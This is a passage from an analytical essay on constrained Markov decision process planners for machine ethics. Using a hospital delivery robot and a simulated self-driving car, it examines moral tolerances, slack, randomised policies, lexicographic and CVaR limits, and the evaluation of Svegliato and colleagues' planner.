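To see why, suppose the robot makes three deliveries in a longer shift. Each has the same two penalties as before, but the ward route saves more time on some trips than on others. Taking the long route every time incurs a total penalty of 6. If the tolerance for the whole shift is 9, the robot has 3 units to spare, and each trip through the ward uses 2 of them.

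| Delivery | Value gained by using the ward | Gain per unit of penalty | Best probability of using the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Midday | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Evening | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The robot first uses its tolerance where it gains the most per unit. The tolerance runs out partway through the midday delivery, so the robot randomises only there. If it also randomised in the morning, it could do better by using the ward more in the morning and less at midday. If the two deliveries offered the same gain per unit, it could make the same shift without loss until one of the two choices was certain. The multiplier is 2, the gain per unit of tolerance at midday, where the tolerance runs out.

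In the general case, the linear program has one flow constraint for each state that the robot reaches, plus the moral constraint; states that it never reaches are left out. If a linear program has a best solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Each state that the robot reaches needs at least one action with a non-zero occupancy, so in this solution at most one state has a second such action. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument in a related problem about risk.

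The car simulation by Svegliato and colleagues fits this result. With a tolerance of 9, the car randomises only when it is on the first road in light traffic, choosing between normal and high speed. Everywhere else, the road and the traffic determine its speed.

More constraints can require more randomising. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some best policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. A developer who sets one tolerance for disturbing patients and another for broken promises may therefore get a robot that randomises in two states. Forbidding a state does not increase $M$, because it only removes actions from the program.

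The hospital robot could toss its coin once in the morning, record the result and follow a fixed plan all day. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a process that is sure to end and has one constraint needs only one random choice, made at the start between two policies that differ in one state.

### The error of keeping only the likeliest action

Having the robot always take the most probable action in each state removes the randomness from a policy, but the resulting policy may break the moral constraint. The 2021 paper gives this method for obtaining a policy with one action per state in its sketch of the proof that links policies to occupancy measures. The method works when the solution already has no randomness.

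With a tolerance of 3.5, the hospital robot should take the ward route three times in four. If it keeps only the most likely action, it takes the ward route every time, and its expected penalty is 4, which exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2.5, the ward route's probability is 1/4, so under the same rule the robot always takes the long route. This stays within the tolerance but lowers the task value from 7 to 6.

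The safe way to avoid randomness is to search only among policies that assign one action to each state. With a tolerance of 3.5, the best of these takes the long route and earns 3 fewer units of task value than the random policy. On a larger problem, the search may be impractical. Suppose a planner must choose which of many deliveries should go through a ward, and each saves a different amount of time and carries a different penalty. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that with just two constraints, even finding out whether any policy without randomness satisfies both is NP-hard.

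### Leaving a duty to chance

Under the hospital robot's penalties, breaking the promise is half as bad as disturbing the ward, so Ross's duty proper would be to take the long route every time. A coin toss is a natural way to choose between equally right acts, but here it rations a fixed allowance of avoidable wrongdoing, which the robot uses to do its task better.

The randomness also differs from ordinary risk. A robot that enters a ward without knowing whether the patients are asleep takes a risk that it can avoid only by going another way. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its route creates the uncertainty itself and resolves it before setting off, so if it enters the ward, it is certain to disturb the patients. The moral constraint does not distinguish between the two cases, because it depends only on the average penalty. With a tolerance of 3, half of all trips exceed the limit and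 no trip has a penalty of exactly 3. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint on expected behaviour may guarantee nothing about an individual decision.

The penalty is also averaged over starting states. Suppose there is no parcel on half of all days, so the robot stays put and incurs no penalty. These idle days bring the average penalty down to $0.5\times4=2$, so with a tolerance of 2 the robot can go through the ward and disturb the patients every day there is a parcel. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, but under a constraint the best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is.

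*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the practical objection that random decisions are hard to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. Recording the random numbers behind each choice would let an investigator reproduce it. But a patient who asks why the robot woke her would still hear that the random draw had gone against her. People do accept random allocation in clinical trials, where it serves a purpose they can understand, which is to make the comparison between treatments fair.

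Randomising can also be fair to the people affected, because it spreads the burden over everyone. If the model covers two deliveries with a combined tolerance of 6, the robot can achieve the same average as before without randomising, by going through the ward once and taking the long route once. But if the ward trip is always on a Monday, Monday's patients bear the whole burden. This is a reason to randomise between burdens that someone has to bear, and in the hospital nobody has to be woken.

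*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a stricter constraint, which requires the limit to hold again at every later point, given what has happened so far. It proves that some best policy then needs no randomness. Under this rule, a robot with a tolerance of 3 could never enter the ward, because its penalty would be 4 as soon as it did. It would always take the long route, for a task value of 6. The 2 extra units of value it gained by randomising came entirely from trips that exceeded the limit.

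### When the probabilities are unknown or the rule is not a sum

The linear program requires the transition probabilities. A robot that lacks them can use *reinforcement learning* to improve its policy by trial and error. A common approach for constrained problems is to learn the weight given to penalties along with the policy. The learning algorithm raises this weight when the average penalty is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

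This is hard because the hospital robot prefers the ward whenever the penalty weight is below 2 and the long route whenever it is above 2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a similar problem with one state and two actions. The policy settled at the right mixture only when the program adjusted the weight quickly and the policy slowly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between the two actions. According to the post, nearly all the learning papers that used two speeds adjusted the policy quickly and the weight slowly. Trial and error also raises a moral problem, because the robot may exceed its tolerance many times before it finds a policy that does not.

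Some rules are also hard to write as a sum of penalties. Svegliato and colleagues suggest nonlinear programming for moral principles that are not linear in the occupancies, and they think utilitarianism and Kantianism might need it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead wrote norms as logical rules with exceptions and had a theorem prover check each action during training. The learner received a fixed punishment whenever the prover could show that an action was forbidden. The size of the punishment did not matter, because the learner looked first for the policies with the least punishment, then for the best score among them.

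Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earned points but violated a duty of benevolence. Training with the norms reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 0.851 to 0.142. When the prover also blocked forbidden actions during play, the average fell to 0.001, and the player won 86.3% of its games. With blocking but without norm training, the player ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, because it had not learned to plan around the prohibition.

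Neufeld's system does not punish an agent for violating a norm that a stronger norm overrides. This suits a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid causing such conflicts itself. Penalising only departures from GenEth's top-ranked action has the same problem. Neufeld's system also punishes all forbidden actions equally, so it cannot encourage the agent to choose the lesser of two wrongs.

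*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* handles rules such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". Its logic lets developers combine and nest such rules in ways that a single sum of penalties cannot generally express. Although the title mentions reinforcement learning, the method uses known transition probabilities. It starts with a policy that satisfies the rule, then goes through the states one at a time and switches to a better action whenever the rule would still hold.

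The method's result always satisfies the rule but may be far from the best. On a test problem with six states, it stopped at a task value of 26.03 when the best was 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it continue past such points, but with the hazard rule it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. It also considers only policies that name one action per state, so it would miss the true optimum where a constraint makes randomising worthwhile.

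*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a recent paper on constrained reinforcement learning, also deals with transition probabilities that are only roughly known. It plans for the worst case within a set of possible probabilities, and compares a constraint on the average with one that must hold at every step. Under the average constraint, mixing a rewarding action that breaks the limit with a safe one can be strictly better than always taking either action. Mixing never helps under the step-by-step constraint, because any chance of taking the unsafe action counts as a violation.

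## Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance, $\tau$, caps the expected total penalty, so it determines how much the planner may neglect its duties for the sake of the task. For example, if the hospital robot goes through the ward, it disturbs sleeping patients, for a penalty of 4 and a task value of 10. If it takes the long route, it breaks a promise to deliver by noon, for a penalty of 2 and a task value of 6.

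### Zero, the minimum and slack

With a tolerance of zero, a policy passes only if it has no chance of neglecting any duty that carries a penalty. This makes every duty on the list absolute, which goes further than Kant, who let duties such as relieving distress give way. In the hospital example, every route involves neglecting a duty, so no policy passes.

The lowest tolerance that some policy can meet is the *minimum penalty*, $J_{\min}$, which is 2 in the hospital example. At that tolerance, the robot neglects its duties in the least serious way it can, and uses task value only to choose among policies with the minimum penalty. For example, if a route through the basement also delivered late and disturbed nobody, but earned 5 instead of the long route's 6, the robot would take the long route.

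Any tolerance above the minimum contains *slack*, which is permission to neglect duties more than the situation requires:

$$\text{slack}=\tau-J_{\min}$$

How permissive a tolerance is depends on the lowest penalty the robot can achieve. With a tolerance of 4, a robot with a route that neglects no duty has a slack of 4, the hospital robot has a slack of 2, and a robot whose lowest-penalty route has a penalty of 4 has no slack. A developer therefore can't judge a tolerance without calculating this minimum, which takes one more run of the linear program with the penalties as the quantity to minimise.

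The self-driving car in Svegliato and colleagues' experiments could always avoid neglecting its duties, so the minimum penalty was zero and every tolerance they tested (3, 6 and 9) allowed more neglect than necessary. Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cut the loss of task value on the first trip from 16.07% to 7.91%. The car saved that time by driving too fast for the conditions on some roads, though no other duty required it to.

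### Neglecting a duty to save time

For Ross, only a weightier duty can override a duty. He thought that helping a stranger comes before a promise "when and only when" the help would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial. With a tolerance of 4, the hospital robot goes through the ward every time. This keeps its promise but disturbs the patients, which carries twice the penalty of breaking the promise. The moral constraint permits this act despite its worse balance of duties, and the robot chooses it for the 4 extra units of task value.

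*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a geometric version of the problem. An agent has to cross a map with an unsafe region in the middle, and its risk is the share of its path that lies inside that region. If the limit on risk is above zero, the agent cuts through the region to arrive sooner. It goes around the region only if the limit is zero or if safety ranks strictly above speed.

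A defender of slack can reply that task value may itself represent a duty. Ross held that people with no special obligations ought to do whatever produces the most good, so a delivery that helps patients has moral weight. An assigned task can also resemble a promise. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares designs for agents that may abandon a task on moral grounds. Its "dutiful" agents also preserve commitments to assigned tasks and behave quite differently from agents that weigh only rules and outcomes.

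But if speed matters morally, the developer can add it to the list of duties. Suppose a late parcel delays a patient's treatment, and the developer sets a penalty of 3 for this. The long route then has a total penalty of 5 and the ward route still has 4, so the ward route is the better act and the robot needs no slack to take it. With a penalty of 1 for the delay, the long route has a total of 3 and remains the better act. Slack lets the robot take the ward route without this comparison, so with a tolerance of 4 it goes through the ward whether it is carrying an urgent blood sample or a box of envelopes.

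Another reply is to set the tolerance to the minimum, which the model determines, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. This meets the objection provided that the penalties capture everything Ross would weigh, including the good an act does.

The shortfall itself can also be defended as a way to *satisfice*, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) criticised the Andersons for building on Ross and argued that machines may eventually have a single duty, to satisfice expected welfare. Their imagined medical assistant, HedonMed, would find all the satisfactory actions and carry out any one of them. The planner similarly separates the policies that pass from those that fail, then chooses among the passing policies by task value.

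Lucas and Comstock's account gives slack little support, though. They call an action good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy, and waking a ward fails that test. They also count the effort of gathering information as part of the choice, which is a common reason for settling for less than the best. But a linear program finds the minimum penalty about as easily as a higher one, so the planner saves no effort by accepting more than the minimum. They also don't hold to satisficing throughout, since they end by giving machines the duty to produce the greatest good.

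A better argument for slack is that people put pedestrians at slightly more risk whenever they drive instead of staying at home, and few think this wrong. A car that minimised penalties might never make a journey. Ross could answer that the good a journey does should be weighed against its risks, but no developer can list every benefit of every journey. Slack can serve as a rough allowance for the missing benefits, but a poor one, because it is just as large when the journey is pointless.

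### When no policy passes

With a tolerance of 1.5, no policy for the hospital robot stays within the limit. On Ross's account there is always a right act, because the right act is the best one available, and at least one option is no worse than the others, however bad they all are.

An empty result can be useful before the robot is deployed, because it shows that the hospital must promise fewer deliveries by noon, find another route or accept that its standard is too strict. It doesn't help during a shift if a corridor closes and every remaining plan exceeds the tolerance. The robot still has to do something, and waiting in the post room would also break the promise.

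The remedy is to solve two problems in turn. Let $c(s,a)$ be the average penalty that action $a$ brings in state $s$. The planner first finds the minimum, using the same flow constraints as before:

$$J_{\min}=\min_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

It then maximises task value subject to

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\max(\tau,J_{\min})$$

With a tolerance of 1.5, the first step gives 2 and the second gives the long route. A developer who wants no slack can use $J_{\min}$ as the limit every time and drop $\tau$.

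Minimising one quantity completely before considering the next is called *lexicographic* optimisation, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms that do this for any number of ranked rewards. A system for norm-following agents in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with "defeated" norms, which does not count as a violation, and only then maximises reward. The second step resembles Ross's view that an overridden duty still has some claim on the agent.

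Always using the minimum also removes the coin tosses. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with discounting, a lexicographic problem always has a best policy that assigns one action to each state and is best from every starting state. With a tolerance, neither property is guaranteed. They trace the difference to independence, a standard principle of rational choice: if one option is better than another, it should stay better when both are combined with the same chance of a third outcome. With a tolerance of 2, the hospital robot breaks this principle, because it takes the long route if there is a parcel every day but switches to the ward if half the days are idle.

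The drawback of strict ranking is that the smallest difference in penalty outweighs any amount of task value. Suppose a detour around the whole site has a penalty of 1.99 and a task value of 0.5. The two-step planner would take it, giving up 5.5 units of task value to reduce the penalty by 0.01. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ranking suits only goals that nobody should trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon. They mention a 2015 algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that ranks goals but allows some slack in each. Here, a slack of 0.01 would return the planner to the long route. With a slack of 0.1, the planner would also go through the ward on 4.5% of trips, which would use up the remaining 0.09.

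### How a limit allows more than it seems to

The tolerance limits the average penalty, so a tolerance of 2 permits not only one broken promise but also a 2% chance of a neglect with a penalty of 100, since $0.02\times100=2$. An inequality in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) bounds how bad the rare cases can get. The average over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of cases is at most the overall average divided by $\varepsilon$. With an overall average of 2, the worst 2% of trips can average up to 100, and the policy with a 2% chance of neglect reaches that bound. *SteinGate* (2026) criticizes limits on expected cost for the same reason, since many safe runs can mask a few catastrophic failures.

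Averaging is sometimes reasonable, because anyone who compares a small risk of serious harm with a certain but minor harm needs some way to weigh them, and multiplying by the probability is the usual one. But the result depends heavily on how bad the developer judges the serious harm to be, which is hard to get right. If the neglect is ten times as bad as the developer thought, the true expected penalty is 20, and the robot may be running that risk only to save time.

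No finite penalty can express "never", as with the ban on driving at high speed in heavy traffic. With a tolerance of 1 and a penalty of 100, the robot may do the forbidden act on 1% of trips. Shakerinava and colleagues define an infinitely bad outcome as one that makes any gamble worse than every safe option, however small its probability. To see why a single number cannot represent it, suppose that the outcome is worth $-M$, a safe option is worth 6, and a risky option is worth 10 unless the outcome occurs, which has probability $\varepsilon$. The risky option has the higher average whenever

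$$10(1-\varepsilon)-M\varepsilon>6,\quad\text{so}\quad\varepsilon<\frac{4}{10+M}$$

Even if $M$ is a million, the planner will accept any risk up to just under 4 in a million for 4 extra units.

The developer therefore has to forbid the act separately. A ban works for driving at high speed past a crowd, which a car can be sure to avoid, but not for hitting a pedestrian, because every journey carries some chance of that and a total ban would rule out every policy. In such cases the planner can pursue three goals in order of priority: minimising the probability of the terrible outcome, minimising the penalties, and maximising task value.

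The 2021 paper discounts penalties in its linear program but not in its definition of the moral principle, so a policy can satisfy the program but violate the principle as defined. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a robot disturbs ten wards, one at each step from 0 to 9, with a penalty of 4 each time. The total penalty is 40 under the definition but 26.05 in the program, so the policy passes the program's test with a tolerance of 27. Discounting also gives patients in the last ward less protection than those in the first, only because the robot reaches them later.

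Discounting would make sense if the robot had a one-in-ten chance of breaking down at each step, because it would then be less likely to reach the later wards. Otherwise, it seems irrelevant when a wrong occurs. According to *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), limits on the probability of a failure usually apply to undiscounted cost, no matter when the failure happens. A developer who wants to keep discounting the reward can add the step number to the state and raise later penalties to compensate. For example, the discount reduces a penalty of 4 at step 10 to about 1.4, so the developer would have to enter it as 11.47 for it to count in full.

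If a robot replans during a shift and each new plan gets the full tolerance, the shift's total penalty can exceed that tolerance. In the earlier example of three deliveries and a tolerance of 9, the ward route adds 6 units of task value in the morning, 4 at midday and 2 in the evening. The best plan uses the ward in the morning, chooses the route by coin toss at midday and takes the long route in the evening, for an expected penalty of $4+3+2=9$. If the robot replans after the morning delivery, again with a tolerance of 9, it uses the ward for both remaining trips, because their combined penalty is only 8. The day's total is then 12.

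Subtracting the penalties already incurred does not fully solve this. After the morning, 5 units remain and the robot still tosses a coin at midday. If it goes through the ward, only 1 unit remains for the evening, when even the long route incurs 2, so the day's total is at least 10. If it goes the long way, 3 units remain and it tosses a coin again in the evening, for an average total of 9. The average over both cases is therefore at least 9.5, still above the tolerance. The robot should instead carry forward the expected penalty of its original plan from the current state onwards. In the evening that is 2, whichever way the midday coin fell. A planner that always uses the minimum avoids the problem because it has no allowance to renew.

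### One tolerance or several

A developer can also give each duty its own tolerance. This is the usual form of a constrained MDP, in which the planner maximises one reward while keeping each of $m$ other quantities within a separate limit (*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, 2022).

If each duty has its own limit, the developer doesn't have to weigh the duties against each other. The hospital could allow one disturbed ward a month and three late parcels a week without deciding how many late parcels are as bad as one disturbance. Separate limits also prevent the planner from using all of a shared tolerance to violate whichever duty most hinders the task.

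However, they make conflicts harder to resolve. Suppose that the hospital sets a tolerance of 1 for disturbing patients and 1 for breaking promises. If the robot uses the ward with probability $p$, the limits require

$$4p\le1\quad\text{and}\quad2(1-p)\le1$$

The first limit requires $p$ to be at most 0.25 and the second requires it to be at least 0.5, so no policy satisfies both. A pooled tolerance of 2 would have allowed the long route. Separate limits can also force the worse choice. With a tolerance of 4 for disturbances and zero for broken promises, the robot must go through the ward every time, even though that is the more serious neglect of duty.

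*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes handling conflicting limits by adding them one at a time in order of importance and checking after each whether any policy still meets them all. If quiet comes first in the hospital, $p$ can be at most 0.25. No policy can then meet the limit on broken promises, and the lowest promise penalty the robot can achieve is 1.5, by going through the ward a quarter of the time.

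A pooled tolerance is closer to Ross's view than separate limits for each duty. In his example of the accident, a strict limit on broken promises would rule out the rescue however many people were hurt, whereas a pool lets the planner neglect a trivial duty to fulfil a grave one. Ranking the limits has the same fault as separating them, since it fixes in advance which duty takes priority. Separate limits do make sense for keeping one group of people from bearing all the effects of neglected duties, but this concerns fairness between people more than the weight of duties.

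### Limits on the worst trips

A limit can apply to the average over the worst trips rather than all of them. Engineers call this average *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it as the constraint for a moving robot. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the worst 10% of episodes to look for policies that meet their safety budget on average but exceed it in bad cases. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a third kind of limit, which caps the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold.

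The choice makes a large difference to what passes:

| Policy | Average penalty | Average of worst 10% | Chance of more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ward half the time, long route otherwise | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 2% chance of a penalty of 100, otherwise none | 2 | 20 | 2% |

All three policies meet a limit of 3 on the average, but only the first meets it on the worst tenth of trips. If the rule is instead that at most 5% of trips may exceed 3, the first and third policies pass, because the size of the excess doesn't matter.

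Under the limit on the worst tenth of trips, the hospital robot can still use the ward occasionally. If it does so with probability $p \le 0.1$, the average penalty over the worst tenth is $2+20p$. A limit of 3 therefore allows $p$ to be as high as 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the same limit applies to the average over all trips.

These limits are harder to compute with because they depend on the total penalty for a whole trip. The state generally has to include the penalty so far, which makes the model larger. When a robot learns from experience, rare failures are also hard to measure because few of them appear in the data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* addresses this with a cautious estimate based on the mean and variance of the cost. Ross's objection also applies to all of these limits. With a limit of 4 on the worst tenth, the robot may still go through the ward every time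 to save a few minutes.

### Ranked moral theories and the lost insulin

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, do not use a moral tolerance. Their planner takes several moral theories, which the developer can rank or leave equal, and looks for the policy that people would have least reason to regret. It always returns the best policy available, and they contrast this with the 2021 method, which may find no moral solution.

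The method adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of *hypothetical retrospection*, which means judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against a policy if another policy could have led to a better outcome and already had better prospects when the agent chose. A higher-ranked theory can prevent the outcome from counting if it favours the original policy. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability of outcomes that count against it, summed over the theories. The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

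Their test case is a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to take it. New insulin will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. One theory counts each death as −10 and the other forbids stealing absolutely. With the two theories equal, the results are:

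| Policy | Chance that Hal dies | Expected welfare | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 84% | −8.4 | 0.84 |
| Take the insulin | 25% | −5 | 1 |

Waiting counts as a mistake whenever Hal dies, while stealing the insulin always counts as one because it breaks the rule against stealing. The method therefore favours waiting. If welfare ranks above that rule, the method favours taking the insulin.

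The result for equal theories is hard to accept because non-acceptability measures how likely regret is but not how serious. Stealing a vial counts as much as a death, and the answer would be the same if each death counted as −1,000. With penalties of 10 for a death and $t$ for the theft, the expected penalty would be 8.4 for waiting and $5+t$ for stealing, so Hal should take the insulin if $t$ is below 3.4. Somebody would have to say how bad theft is compared with death, but answering Ross's question of which duty is "more of a duty" here requires that too.

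Kolker and colleagues then ran a larger version with 20 steps of ten minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin and might end up under arrest on the way to Carla's house. He can also leave her money. This time they separated Hal's welfare from Carla's:

| Priorities | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
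| Hal above Carla | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on stealing without compensation equal, Carla below | Take the insulin and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

With the ban added on equal terms, the planner chose to steal, the opposite of its choice in the small model. This is probably because waiting through 20 steps means almost certain death, while a Hal who sets out to steal usually dies before he finds the insulin, so few outcomes involve a theft. The run in the last row included compensation but also moved Carla's welfare down the ranking, so its lower figure does not show that compensation alone makes the theft more acceptable.

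Strict ranking gives extreme answers here too. If Carla ranks first, Hal must stay at home because any risk to her is too much. If Hal ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to her. Kolker and colleagues expect the method's running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

They do have a budget, but it limits the cost of the task. The planner picks the least objectionable policy within that budget. In the hospital example, this would mean requiring a task value of, say, at least 8 and minimising the penalty. The robot would then use the ward half the time, as it does with a tolerance of 3, so a budget can also force avoidable neglect.

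The two approaches lead to different plans when circumstances improve. Suppose the hospital opens a new corridor that lets the robot deliver the parcel by noon without disturbing anyone, for a task value of 9 and no penalty. With a tolerance of 3, the robot would still go through the ward on three trips out of four, waking the patients to raise its average task value from 9 to 9.75. With a required task value of 8, it would use the new corridor every time.

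## Checking how the planner behaves

The published evidence for the method is a demonstration in a library, a set of driving simulations and a user study with seven people. All of it comes from the researchers who designed the planner.

### The price of morality

Svegliato and colleagues measure how much the moral constraint costs the task. The *price of morality*, $\psi$, is the largest loss of task value, over all states, from obeying the constraint:

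$$\psi=\max_{s}\left|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\right|$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy without the constraint and $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy that satisfies it. For the hospital robot, the ward route is worth 10 and the long route is worth 6. The constraint lowers the value of the robot's best policy by 4 with a tolerance of 2, by 2 with a tolerance of 3, and by 0 with a tolerance of 4. These losses are 40%, 20% and 0% of the unconstrained value.

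Nashed and colleagues say they chose the maximum over the mean or median because an average can hide a state in which the robot loses a lot. But with the maximum, the price can stay the same while the robot gets better at its task. Suppose the robot starts half its trips from each of two post rooms. From the first, the ward route gains 6 units of task value and adds 2 units of penalty. From the second, it gains 8 and adds 4. With no slack, the robot never uses the ward, and the price is 8. One extra unit of tolerance lets it use the ward on every trip from the first room. This raises the average task value by 3, but the price stays at 8 because trips from the second room haven't changed. Nashed and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation of cars merging into one lane, though under a utilitarian principle rather than duties.

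The maximum loss also covers states the robot never reaches, where the linear program does not determine the action. An arbitrary action in an unused storeroom could therefore determine the loss reported for the whole system. It is safer to report the loss from the starting states as well.

The hospital robot loses no task performance to the ethical constraint when the tolerance is high enough for it to wake the patients on every trip, so a small loss isn't evidence of good conduct.

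### A library and a city

In 2020, Svegliato and colleagues demonstrated the planner on a grid representing a library. The robot moves one square at a time and occasionally slips sideways. Without duties, it takes the shortest path to its goal. With the duties Quiet Operation and Personal Space, it takes a longer path, which lowers task value by 12.7 units, or 15.2%. This is a single example, published without its penalties or tolerance. It shows that the program works and that duties can change a route, but a simple ban on squares near people might have produced the same path.

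The 2021 simulations are more informative. The city has streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. When the car turns onto a road, it finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives at the limit, 10 mph under it or 10 mph over it. A turn takes 5 seconds, and each 10 mph of acceleration takes 2. The reward depends on time, so a price of 16% means roughly that the trip takes 16% longer. The prices on three trips were:

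| Moral constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| High speed forbidden | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| High speed forbidden, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

The last row should also give the extra travel time with a tolerance of zero, because the fastest way to obey both bans is to drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which neglects neither duty. On the first trip, then, the first 3 units of tolerance cut the extra travel time by 5.06 percentage points, the next 3 by 4.11 and the last 3 by 4.05. The returns diminish on the other trips too, as expected from a planner that uses its tolerance first where it saves the most time.

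The prices fall as the tolerance rises and increase with the number of forbidden states, which Svegliato and colleagues call appropriate. A correct planner should do at least as well from the start of a trip when a constraint is loosened, whatever the duties are, because loosening only adds policies to choose from. A different pattern would therefore have suggested a bug, but this one is little evidence that the car drives ethically. The highest price in the experiment, 94.43%, was for a version based on virtue ethics that avoided highways and crowded places, and much of it came from taking detours.

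The simulations also use the same model for planning and testing, so the planner's assumptions about pedestrians are exactly right, which they would not be on a real road.

### Where the car used its tolerance

In the published example with a tolerance of 9, the car drives from home to the office along Gray Street, a service road and a highway. It uses all its tolerance on Gray Street. In heavy traffic there, it always drives at the speed limit instead of below it, and in light traffic it sometimes exceeds the speed limit. It neglects no duty on the other two roads.

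The speeds may explain why. If Gray Street has a city street's limit of 25 mph, driving at 25 mph instead of 15 saves 96 seconds per mile, and driving at 35 instead of 25 saves 41. On a highway, driving at 85 mph instead of 75 saves less than 6. If the penalty for neglecting careful operation is similar on every road, the planner will tend to neglect it on slow streets, where people are most likely to be on foot. The planner will also neglect it in heavy traffic before light traffic, unless the penalty in heavy traffic is at least 2.3 times as high. Nobody chose this pattern deliberately, and it isn't visible from the penalties in the table.

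Svegliato and colleagues did not print the penalty values in the paper, but we can infer two things about them from the car's behaviour. The car neglects careful operation less than once per trip on average, yet this uses up a tolerance of 9, so at least one of the penalties must be greater than 9. The penalty in heavy traffic must also increase with speed. Otherwise, a car already neglecting the duty by driving at the limit could have driven 10 mph faster at no extra penalty. Their software, Morality.js, is open source, but a reader can't judge from the paper alone how much danger a tolerance of 9 allows.

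### Seven developers and one requirement

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether the method helps developers. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics, and gave them a model of the city in which the car had to reach the office from any starting point. The car was allowed one violation per trip on average, either driving at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic, but could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert implemented these rules twice, in random order, once by editing the reward and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance.

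With the penalty method, every policy met the requirement and was the best available for the task, and the work took 24 minutes on average. Editing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies failed, some because they broke the requirement and were too fast, and others because they obeyed it but were slower than necessary.

The result supports only the narrow claim that engineers who already have a precise requirement can implement it more reliably this way. The sample is small even for that claim. If the true failure rate were 35%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all seven participants would succeed. The participants were also specialists, and other developers might do worse.

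The requirement also suited the penalty method because its first part was already a limit on an expected total. The best policy under such a limit may choose between actions at random, and editing the reward can't reliably produce a policy like that. Even a perfect developer using that method might therefore have had to choose between a car that broke the rule and one that was too slow.

The study didn't test whether the requirement was a good one. The requirement lets the car speed once per trip just to save time, and Ross would want to know which duty justified that. A more demanding study could give developers an instruction such as "drive considerately near schools", let them choose the duties and penalties, and have ethicists judge how the car drives.

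### How researchers evaluate machine ethics

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that the specification is the right one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes earlier examples of both in machine ethics. Dennis and colleagues verified a robot's "consequence engine", which simulates the outcomes of possible actions and selects the most ethical action. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test was an attempt at validation. The user study is closer to verification, because the specification was given.

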